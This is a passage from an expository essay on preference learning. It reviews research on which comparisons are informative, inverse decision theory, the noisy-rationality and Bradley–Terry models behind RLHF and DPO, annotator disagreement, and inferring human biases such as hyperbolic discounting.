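A larger difference makes the person's concern for the laptop easier to detect, until the answer becomes so predictable that we learn almost nothing from it. People answer the best question in the table correctly 92 percent of the time, so most of us would call it fairly easy. How much information a learner loses by following the easy-decision rule therefore depends on how easy a decision has to be. A learner that accepted the 5-centimetre question would lose little, but one that accepted only the 20-centimetre question would learn almost nothing about strength.

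Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the general form of this calculation to decide which pairs of chatbot answers are worth labelling. They look for pairs that differ in varied ways but are only moderately far apart in reward. They compare an obvious choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is. In tests with three language models, their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives and gave more stable results. But other AI models supplied the labels, so the tests don't show how well people would judge these comparisons.

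### Decisions under uncertainty

Another way to learn about trade-offs is to watch people decide when they don't know all the facts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) call this inverse decision theory in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor might treat a patient who doesn't need it or fail to treat one who does, and Laidlaw and Russell show that a single number c between 0 and 1 is enough to describe how the doctor weighs these two mistakes. Needless treatment has weight c, and a missed heart attack has weight 1 − c.

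Let q be the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, given what the doctor can see. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected cost of q × (1 − c). The difference is

q × (1 − c) − (1 − q) × c = q − c,

so the best policy is to treat whenever q is at least c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment has a c of 0.1, and treats every patient whose risk is 10 percent or more.

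If tests always settled the diagnosis, q would be either 0 or 1. A doctor with a c of 0.1 would then treat the same patients as one with a c of 0.9, and a learner could not tell them apart however many decisions it observed. Laidlaw and Russell make the same point about quarantine. Nobody would detain a traveller whom a perfect test had cleared of a dangerous disease, but people disagree about whether to detain one with some symptoms and no test result. Their decisions in the uncertain case show how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

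When the diagnosis is uncertain, the learner can find c by looking for the level of risk at which the doctor starts to treat. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, to come within ε of c with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (density × ε)

decisions, where the density measures how common patients with a risk close to c are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to come within 0.05 of c with 95 percent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs about 740.

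### Doctors who don't choose perfectly

These results assume that the doctor always makes the best decision, but Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor may ignore every test result except blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner has this information, it can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone and look for the threshold as before. Otherwise, it may also have to work out which measurements the doctor uses. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is possible under a further technical condition, but halving the margin of error then takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

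In both cases, the doctor must make the best possible use of whatever information they consider. Assuming that their decisions are nearly optimal isn't enough. A doctor with a c of 0.1 who sets the threshold slightly too high, at 0.12, does almost as well as possible, but behaves exactly like a perfect doctor with a c of 0.12, so even unlimited data could not distinguish the two.

The learner and the doctor must also agree about the risks. Suppose a doctor with a c of 0.1 overestimates small risks, as people often seem to do with lotteries, and perceives a 5 percent chance as 10 percent. This doctor will start treating at a true risk of 5 percent. The learner will infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as needless treatment, when the doctor actually considers it nine times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not weigh probabilities as their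 theory requires, and leave this problem to later work.

They also argue that uncertain decisions allow for more realistic mistakes. When the right answer is obvious, they say, people can only slip at random or get it wrong every time, and a doctor whose patient is clearly having a heart attack seems unlikely to do either. That may be true of doctors, but many of the employees with dominated health plans kept making the same clear mistake.

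### Two kinds of difficulty

A decision can be easy even when the facts are uncertain, so Laidlaw and Russell's recommendation to learn from decisions without an obvious answer need not contradict the easy-decision rule. If there is a 50% chance that a patient is having a heart attack, a doctor with a c of 0.1 should clearly treat them, because treating is better by 0.4 on a scale where the worst mistake has a loss of 0.9. Conversely, the question about a distant digit of pi has a fixed answer, but the decision is hard.

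Some of the conflict remains, because the decisions that fix c most precisely are the ones where q is close to c, and in those the two options are almost equally good. A tired doctor could easily go either way on a patient with a risk of 10.5 percent. A cautious learner could ignore such cases and rely only on the clear decisions. If the doctor treats everyone with a risk above 15 percent and nobody with a risk below 5 percent, the learner can infer that c is between 0.05 and 0.15, so this doctor considers a missed heart attack between about 6 and 19 times as bad as needless treatment. If the learner had relied only on decisions about patients whose diagnosis was certain, it could not infer anything about this trade-off.

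The easy-decision rule can therefore reveal approximate trade-offs if people make easy decisions about a wide enough range of uncertain cases. Using the rule still requires a way to recognise easy decisions without knowing c, such as how quickly the doctor decided.

### Questions that are easy to answer but hard to predict

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative decisions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that clears plates from a table and has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. A popular method called volume removal picks the question that should rule out the most possibilities, so the robot asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would split the range in half, but the owner can't see the difference between the two speeds. Bıyık and colleagues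 prove that, by this method's own standard, no question is better than asking the owner to choose between two identical movements. They think the method works in practice only because its search usually stops at some other question first.

They propose choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer.

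We can measure both in bits, where a coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Suppose the robot thinks two reward functions, R1 and R2, are equally likely, and considers three questions:

| Question | Picks the first option under R1 | Picks the first option under R2 | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical movements | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
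| Keeping a foot or losing it | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| The best movement for R1 or the best for R2 | 98% | 2% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The robot already knows the answer to the easy question about the foot, but it can't predict the answer to the last question, which is just as easy for the person. Easy questions can therefore be very informative while the robot doesn't know which option the person prefers. Once it does, they are less useful for measuring how strong the preference is.

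Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people who watched simulations and 12 who watched a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

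The method relies on a model of the person to judge how easy a question is, and Bıyık and colleagues used noisy rationality with the same amount of noise for every question. The method can therefore rate a hard question as easy. For example, a robot that is unsure whether someone wants to keep their foot might ask them a question that depends on knowing a digit of pi.

According to *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), information gain is now the standard way to choose questions in preference learning. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends it by having the robot create situations to ask about. The robot picks several reward functions the person might have, plans the best route for each, and looks for the most informative pair of routes. It also considers changes to the surroundings, such as gravel in place of grass, that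 would make the routes differ more. In a study, 25 people each answered six questions per task. For carrying things across a table, the median correlation between the learned and correct rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the better of two older methods, though this difference was not statistically significant. For making deliveries, the figures were 0.78 and 0.57. People also rated the new questions easier to answer, at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the older methods.

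### Learning what people find easy

Some researchers avoid relying on a formula by asking people which comparisons they can make. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and asked which walk was closer to a reference video. Participants could also say they couldn't decide, which they did for around 60 percent of the most closely matched pairs and never for the pairs furthest apart. When they did choose, they were right more than 80 percent of the time, even on close pairs. Letting people decline to answer removes many unreliable choices without the learner having to guess which they are. Kadokawa and colleagues use the refusals to train a model that predicts which pairs people can tell apart, and then favour those pairs.

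*CLARIFY* (2025) describes a similar method and tests it on people teaching a simulated figure to walk. They got 87 percent of the questions they answered right, compared with 67 percent when the learner asked about whatever its reward models disagreed on most. The figure also learned to walk better, although each method had only three runs of 100 answers. In another test, with simulated answers, a robot's success rate fell from 78 to 61 percent at turning a dial and from 68 to 49 percent at sweeping an object into a hole when the researchers chose only the clearest questions. They suggest that these questions were too much alike. A learner that follows the easy-decision rule too strictly could fail in the same way, by collecting many reliable answers about the same few things.

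Developers of language models disagree about whether to train on clear or close comparisons. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of answers and found that leaving out the pairs that were hardest for similar models raised win rates by 9 to 16 percent on a standard test. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead recommends keeping the pairs that an already trained model separates least. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that close pairs did harm when the model learned from the comparison, but helped when it learned only to imitate the better answer.

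These studies provide little evidence about human error, because they measure how hard a pair is for a model. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40 percent of pairs and this didn't help, so wrong labels were probably not the main problem. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) may explain part of the disagreement. It compares the gap between a judge's ratings of two answers with the gap the model being trained already assigns them, and favours pairs where the two gaps differ. A pair with a large gap for the judge but a small one for the model is much like a question that is easy for the person to answer but whose answer is hard for the robot to predict.

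### When an easier question leaves out the trade-off

A robot can also make a question easier by telling people what to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee, keeping the coffee away from the laptop but forgetting to keep it away from other people. The robot works out which aspects the demonstrations neglected, asks about those, and explains what it is unsure of. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped the robot learn the correct rewards, and worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload.

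But participants did not significantly prefer having explanations. One wasn't sure how much weight to give the aspect the robot had mentioned, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the aspects. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one aspect, explanations improved the results at first, but the results got worse as the robot asked more questions. The simulated people considered only the aspect the robot named, so their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. For example, a robot that asks only about distance from the laptop can learn that its owner wants the coffee kept well away from it, but not whether they would rather the coffee pass slightly closer to the laptop or to a guest.

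## Noisy rationality as the working assumption

Most preference learners, including robots that choose which questions to ask and chatbots trained on people's ratings, rely on noisy rationality. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that several groups of researchers derived the formula independently, for different reasons. One derivation starts with a person who doesn't insist on the best option.

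### A chooser who settles for good enough

Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions, proposed that they "satisfice", meaning that they accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Suppose we know only how good is good enough. On average, the person accepts a reward that falls short of the best available by an amount ε:

Σ P(a) × R(a) = max R − ε.

Many ways of choosing meet this condition. If three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the person is satisfied with 1.5 on average, they could choose in any of these ways:

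| Way of choosing | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 2 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the middle option | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.81 |
| Never takes the worst option | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Noisy rationality with β = 0.83 | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 1.30 |

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about what the person will do. The principle of maximum entropy is to assume the probabilities with the highest entropy, since any others would build in knowledge that we don't have. To find them, we maximise −Σ P(a) × log P(a) while keeping the average reward fixed and making the probabilities add up to 1. With a multiplier β for the first condition and μ for the second, the maximum is where

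−log P(a) − 1 + β × R(a) + μ = 0.

Under noisy rationality, the probability P(a) that a person chooses option a is proportional to exp(β × R(a)), where R(a) is the option's reward. The closer the person comes to getting the highest possible reward, the higher β is, and if the person does worse than chance, β is negative. The anti-greedy planner, which always takes the worst option, is the extreme negative case. A learner that considers only positive values of β therefore makes a normative assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

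The derivation gives an observer a way to predict a satisficer's choices, but it doesn't describe how a satisficer thinks. Somebody who accepts anything worth at least 1 would never take the option worth 0, yet the formula gives that option a probability of about one in nine. The derivation also doesn't justify using the same β for every decision. If the person in the table faces only the options worth 0 and 1, and again accepts an average shortfall of 0.5, they must be choosing at random, so β falls from 0.83 to zero.

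### From comparisons to chatbots

With only two options, the formula simplifies to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(a) − R(b)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, published in 1952. Chatbot developers usually leave out β, which is the same as setting it to 1.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains how they use the model. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then adjust a reward model, a program that scores answers, until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because without the penalty it would learn to exploit errors in the scores. In theory, the best possible result of this training is

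new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The chatbot ends up noisily rational itself, with 1/λ in the place of β and its old habits as a starting point.

A popular shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this equation to calculate the scores that the chatbot's own probabilities imply, then adjusts the chatbot until those scores fit the annotators' comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it depends on the Bradley–Terry formula as much as the longer procedure does.

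### What mistakes reveal

A learner that assumes perfect choice gives every mistake a probability of zero, so it can't handle even one. Noisy rationality gives mistakes a small probability, so other evidence can outweigh them. The formula also lets the learner combine different kinds of evidence. Ghosal and colleagues treat a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, a comparison as a choice between two outcomes, and an emergency stop as a choice of when to halt the robot.

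The largest gain from assuming noisy rationality is that the learner can infer more about preferences. Two people who always choose perfectly and both like coffee best will behave identically when coffee is available, even if one likes tea almost as much and the other hates it. If they are noisily rational, the first will take tea more often. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a learner that knows a noisily rational person's complete policy can rank every possible policy by how well it serves that person.

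We can see how much this depends on mistakes by assuming instead that people eventually stop making them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone still learning what they like, such as a new user of a film service, whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the person's own choices.

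The observer can't do much better than that. Suppose two viewers both value thrillers at 1, but one values comedies at 0.9 and the other at 0. Both try each kind a few times and then watch only thrillers. Their viewing records can be identical, so even after a million films we couldn't tell which of them likes comedies. The paper proves that for any method of inferring the rewards, there is some learner without lasting regret for whom the method's average error never shrinks to zero.

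If the viewer instead settles into noisy rationality with a known β, how often they choose each genre is enough to estimate the difference in value between genres. For example, if β is 1 and they end up choosing thrillers 73 percent of the time and comedies 27 percent, the difference must be ln(73/27), or about 1. The more films they watch, the less their early experiments affect the estimate. The paper proves a guarantee for this method but leaves some stronger claims about noisily rational learners as conjectures.

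Neither assumption implies the other. The viewer who keeps choosing comedies 27 percent of the time loses 0.27 per film on average, so they have lasting regret. We can measure how much they prefer thrillers only because they keep choosing comedies by mistake. If they choose comedies for variety instead, the same calculation gives a precise but wrong answer. Many students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment similarly switched between lotteries on purpose.

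### Ambiguities that remain when the formula is true

Even if people follow the formula exactly, a learner can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. This matters when an assistant serves two people and has to decide whose wish is stronger.

A second ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Suppose a reward counts for only 0.9 of its value if it comes one step later. A walker passes a corner on the way to a café. We could add an imaginary reward of 9 for reaching the corner and an imaginary penalty of 10 for leaving it on the next step. The penalty comes one step later, so it also counts as 9, and the two cancel out. The walker would behave the same with or without them. In general, reward shaping replaces R with

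R + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation),

where γ is the discount factor (here 0.9) and Φ can give any number to each situation (here 10 to the corner and 0 to everywhere else).

The learner also can't tell how the reward for an action is divided between its possible outcomes. If a flight is late half the time, a passenger who values arriving on time at 2 and arriving late at 0 behaves just like one who values both at 1. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that, with β fixed, noisily rational behaviour leaves only these two kinds of change undetermined. Both are harmless while circumstances stay the same, because they don't alter the ranking of policies. But if the airline starts arriving on time nine times out of ten, the flight is worth 1.8 to the first passenger and still 1 to the second.

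So far the learner has known the person's beliefs and patience (their discount factor). If it has to infer these too, it has far more unknowns than observations. Rawat and Rust calculate that, with ten situations and three actions, a complete policy contains 20 independent numbers, while the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 321. Even when the beliefs and discount factor are known, economists usually have to assume the value of one action in each situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

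One reward function always fits. It sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This is a noisy version of the greedy account, since it treats everything people do as something they enjoy for its own sake. An employee who goes to work every morning would simply like commuting. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for all the others. With β set to 1, it is

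R(s, a) = log P(a in s) + ν(s) − γ × average of ν(next situation),

where ν(s) can be any guess at how good the person's prospects are in situation s. Each guess gives another reward function that fits perfectly. To choose between them, Shehab and colleagues assume that a person's rewards change as rarely as possible over time, or that they depend on only a few features. Another remedy is to watch the same person in different surroundings. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two settings are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them.

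Comparisons between chatbot answers leave a simpler gap. Rawat illustrates it with the choice between keeping an engine and replacing it, at low or high mileage:

| Mileage | Action | True reward | Reward recovered by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards give the correct difference between keeping and replacing the engine at each mileage, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But the recovered reward for keeping a worn engine is higher than for keeping a good one, because nobody compared the two. Similarly, when people compare answers to the same prompt, we learn which answer they prefer, but not which of two conversations served them better.

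### When people depart from the formula

Nobody follows the formula exactly, so we need to know how much a small departure affects what a preference learner infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that the effect can be enormous, but probably won't be. They measure the difference between the model and the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both give every action the same probability.

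The paper's negative result covers any task in which actions vary continuously, like turning a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions in every situation, but whose true preferences are far from the ones the learner infers. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner tries to infer whether they like high or low numbers. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if they like the very lowest numbers, they are a billion times more likely than predicted to pick from a tiny interval around the number the learner observed. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the observed number was high, the learner will infer that the person likes high numbers when they actually like low ones.

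Such a quirk has to be exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Their positive result excludes it with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a higher reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further must never bring them back to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between model and person,

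where c measures how quickly a reward function becomes less plausible as it moves away from the best fit. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so better models of people lead to better guarantees. The condition can fail, however, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which it does.

They also limit how much divergence a wrong discount factor can cause, but the limit is loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.90 mistaken for 0.91, the limit is about 11. A divergence that large would mean the person's typical action was about 60,000 times more probable than the model predicted, so for people who plan far ahead, the experiments are more reassuring than the theorem.

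In some of these experiments, simulated people crossed a grid where moves went astray 30 percent of the time. They could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of going astray, and others were short-sighted. In other experiments, the task was to land a spacecraft in a video game, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing this game and trained a program to imitate them. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model of the players became less like an expert pilot and more like this imitation, its estimate of the pad's position improved. Small errors in the model never led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the learner had to infer only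 one number in each task.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure errors in the wrong way. Someone who values coffee at 0.001 and someone who values it at −0.001 have nearly the same reward function, but they want opposite things. Skalse and Abate use a scale on which the error is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they are opposites. They ask what a learner can guarantee if it assumes noisy rationality and has unlimited data:

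| What the learner gets wrong | Error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| β, by any amount | 0 |
| The person's discount factor, by any amount | Can be at least 0.5 |
| What the person's actions lead to, by any amount | Can be at least 0.5 |
| The person's choice probabilities, by any amount | Can come as close to 1 as we like |

Reward shaping explains the second row. Suppose the walker's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes it is 0.91. The learner then cannot distinguish a wish for coffee alone from a wish for coffee combined with a reward of 910 for reaching the corner and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. It discounts the penalty to 910, which cancels the reward. The walker discounts the penalty to 900, so under the second account each visit to the corner is worth 10, compared with 1 for a coffee. A large enough Φ will turn any error in the discount factor, however small,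 into a large error in the reward.

The last row is about people who are almost indifferent. With β at 1, a person who values coffee at 0.001 chooses it 50.025 percent of the time, and a person who values it at −0.001 chooses it 49.975 percent of the time. A tiny error in those percentages can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that their proof relies on such nearly empty reward functions, which few people are likely to have. The learner would have to exclude the parts of a reward function that cancel out, because requiring large rewards would still allow large numbers that cancel, like those at the corner.

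Assuming perfect choice is worse than assuming noisy rationality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) finds that a learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no misspecification, while one that assumes noisy rationality tolerates many kinds. The paper also shows that the second learner's inferred reward will be nearly right if and only if the person behaves like a noisily rational person with slightly different preferences. The walker at the closed café behaves like someone who wants exercise, so the learner would infer the wrong reward.

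These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate describe what could go wrong when any reward function is possible. The learner in the spacecraft game was only looking for a landing pad, so it couldn't have wrongly inferred a reward for passing a corner. The danger should therefore grow with the number of reward functions a learner considers, and a model as large as the one fitted to Google Maps trips allows far more such errors. The results about discounting and consequences matter less for chatbots, since an annotator who compares two finished answers doesn't have to plan ahead.

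### Overestimating and underestimating β

With unlimited data, a wrong β only scales the inferred rewards up or down, so a learner doesn't need to get β right, as the first row of Skalse and Abate's table seems to imply. But real learners often have only a handful of choices to learn from and a fixed assumption about how large rewards can be, so β determines how much they should trust each choice.

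Suppose a person values coffee 1 more than tea, and their true β is 1. In three choices, they will take tea at least twice about 18 percent of the time. Say they take tea twice and coffee once, and the learner must decide whether they prefer coffee by 1 or tea by 1. If it assumes a β of 1, it will assign a 73 percent probability to the preference for tea. If it assumes a β of 10, it will assign 99.995 percent. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when someone makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, their true reward function remains among the best fits however low the assumed β is. They therefore recommend guessing low when choosing β.

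Their simulations support this advice. The learner inferred which colours of square a simulated person liked to walk on from five pieces of feedback. One version assumed a β of 1, and another first estimated β by giving the person four known goals and observing five responses to each. When the person was much less reliable than the learner assumed, estimating β greatly reduced regret, and the results were nearly as good as with the true β. Setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high.

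They also tested whether a fitted β could compensate for biases that noisy rationality leaves out. For demonstrations, the results were:

| Simulated bias | Effect of fitting β |
|---|---|
| Undervaluing later rewards | Lower regret |
| Attending only to the most intense moments | Lower regret |
| Overestimating the chance of good outcomes | No improvement |

Even where fitting β helped, a learner that knew the actual bias often did much better. One reason is that a fitted β is useful only if it carries over from known goals to unknown ones. It carried over for short-sighted people, but for optimists the best β varied from goal to goal. Inference could also fail when the formula fit well. Extremely short-sighted people behaved almost exactly as it predicts, with nearly the same β for every goal, but the learner still couldn't tell what they wanted because nearly all the possible reward functions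 fit their behavior equally well.

In one study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. The researchers used slippery controls to make demonstrating difficult. For each goal, the learner estimated β from the person's behaviour on the other four. This improved what it learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The estimate helped especially when the learner could choose the type of feedback, since it could then request comparisons from people who were bad at demonstrating. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons were more informative when it was low.

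Assigning people goals lets the learner observe how the same person acts when they want different things, which it can't do by watching ordinary behaviour. But the learner has to assume that people pursue their own goals as competently as assigned ones, and someone who steers a figure across coloured squares very reliably may still be poor at choosing a pension.

### Annotators who disagree

Chatbot developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward model to them all. The formula then treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60 percent of annotators always prefer answer x and 40 percent always prefer answer y, the learner will infer that x is better by ln(60/40), or 0.41. It would infer the same from a single annotator who weakly preferred x and often chose y by mistake. Estimating β from the pooled data doesn't solve this, because disagreement between careful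 annotators lowers the estimate just as carelessness does.

Rawat points out that pooling annotators' comparisons amounts to a hidden voting rule. It often resembles the Borda count, which ranks each option by how many comparisons it wins. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers x, y, z, and the other 40 percent rank them y, z, x. A majority prefers x to y. But if every pair comes up equally often, x wins 60 percent of its comparisons and y wins 70 percent, because everyone prefers y to z. The reward model will therefore score y highest, though it would have scored x highest if the developers had left out z.

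Pooling can even overrule a unanimous preference. Rawat describes a proof of this by Ge and colleagues (2024), which we can illustrate with answers that vary in detail and warmth. For 60 percent of annotators, both qualities are equally good. The other 40 percent dislike detail and don't care about warmth. They compare these answers, along with a near copy of each:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
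| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The copy of c is very slightly less detailed than c, and it gains twice as much warmth as it loses detail. Everybody prefers it to c, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it is less detailed. But a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of the two qualities will fit the pooled comparisons best with a weight of about 0.27 on detail and almost none on warmth, so it will score the copy below c. Ge and colleagues show that a broad class of similar fitting methods can fail in this way, and propose a rule based on majority votes that never overrules a unanimous preference.

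Another way to handle disagreement is to train for whichever group of annotators the chatbot serves worst. Nash learning replaces the single reward function with a search for a way of answering that no other beats on average in comparisons, so it can handle circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Rawat reports that Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to people with different preferences causes an unavoidable loss of welfare, and that Nash learning keeps the worst-case loss as low as any method can. Annotators may also exaggerate to steer the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) found that training rules that remove the incentive to exaggerate can make the final chatbot worse.

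### Annotators who make the same mistake

These methods decide between people who want different things, but they don't detect when people have misjudged what they want. Random errors are fairly easy to correct if we know how common they are. Suppose 90 percent of annotators prefer x to y, and a random tenth of all labels is flipped. Then x wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of the comparisons. Using the error rate, a learner can recover the original figure as (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.9. Robust DPO, a variant of DPO, corrects for this kind of label noise.

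The correction fails if most errors go in the same direction, as with the confusing labels on the drinks machine. Suppose every annotator wants correct answers, but most choose a wrong answer because it sounds more confident. From the comparisons alone, the learner cannot distinguish these annotators from people who prefer a confident tone to a correct answer. With a lower β, the learner would be less sure but would still favour the wrong answer.

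Economists have designed payments that reward people for reporting their opinions honestly even when nobody can check the answer. These payments discourage lying and laziness, but an annotator who believes a confident but wrong answer will still report a mistaken preference. Some developers replace human annotators with a language model, sometimes guided by written principles. The comparisons then depend on that model's training and on whoever wrote the principles, and can contain errors from both.

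A more direct approach is to help annotators judge better. Rawat describes work by Bowman and colleagues (2022) on whether people working with a language model can supervise tasks they would do badly alone. The researchers used questions that the model answered better than a layperson but worse than an expert. Experts could check the answers, so the researchers could tell when annotators had made a mistake, which they could not have learned from the annotators' choices alone.

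## Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

Noisy rationality treats a person's mistakes as random, so it can't correct for systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, as most of us would conclude, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. No value of β distinguishes these explanations, but a learner given information about how often people underestimate their own work would rate the first as more likely. Researchers have looked for such information in lists of known biases, people's behavior when their goals are known, cognitive science, and people's own judgements about mistakes.

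### Biases with names

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote programs that simulate people with particular biases, and used them to work backwards from behavior to preferences. In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Her route doesn't fit either goal, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she had wanted a donut all along, and would have walked on if she had wanted the café.

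It does make sense if she discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that they lose value quickly at first and then more slowly:

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay).

Here k measures impatience. As an invented example, suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 to Alice, and a meal at the café is worth 14. The nearer branch is three minutes away, the café is six minutes away, and the branch she passes is two minutes before the café.

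| Where Alice is | Value of the nearest donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 14 / 7 = 2 |
| At the door of the second branch | 6 / 1 = 6 | 14 / 3 = 4.7 |

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind at the door. Her friend Beth has the same tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes an eight-minute route that avoids the shop. The trip is still worth it to her, since 14 / 9 is slightly more than 1.5.

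Alice's detour also shows how strong her preference is. With these distances, she would have gone to the nearer branch if the café were worth less than 10.5 to her, and she would have resisted the donut if it were worth more than 18. So she values the café between 1.75 and 3 times as much as a donut.

A real learner isn't given k, whether the person is naive, or what they believe about opening hours. Evans and colleagues assign a prior probability to every combination of these unknowns and the person's possible preferences, then update them all together with Bayes's rule. The same method handles mistaken beliefs like those of the walker at the closed café. Beth's long route goes past a noodle shop that is closed. The higher the probability the learner assigns to Beth having believed the shop was open, the higher the probability it assigns to her having wanted noodles.

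In another test, the same person went to a donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a 59 percent probability that they preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that they preferred donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

Nobody can check what an imaginary person wanted, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 percent inferred a preference for the café. This is close to an even split, so the judges agreed with the model mainly in being unsure, but they clearly weren't just counting visits. Other judges, who had seen Alice go to the café twice before, rated temptation the best explanation for her detour. Judges who hadn't seen that history and weren't told that Alice knew the area more often suggested that she didn't know the nearer branch was open, or liked the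 other one better.

The model assumes that discounting is a bias and that Alice really wants whatever is worth more before discounting. Her behaviour can't establish this. Bernheim and Rangel would say that her choices at the start and at the door simply conflict, and someone could argue that she only appreciated donuts properly once she could smell them.

### Biased behaviour can reveal more

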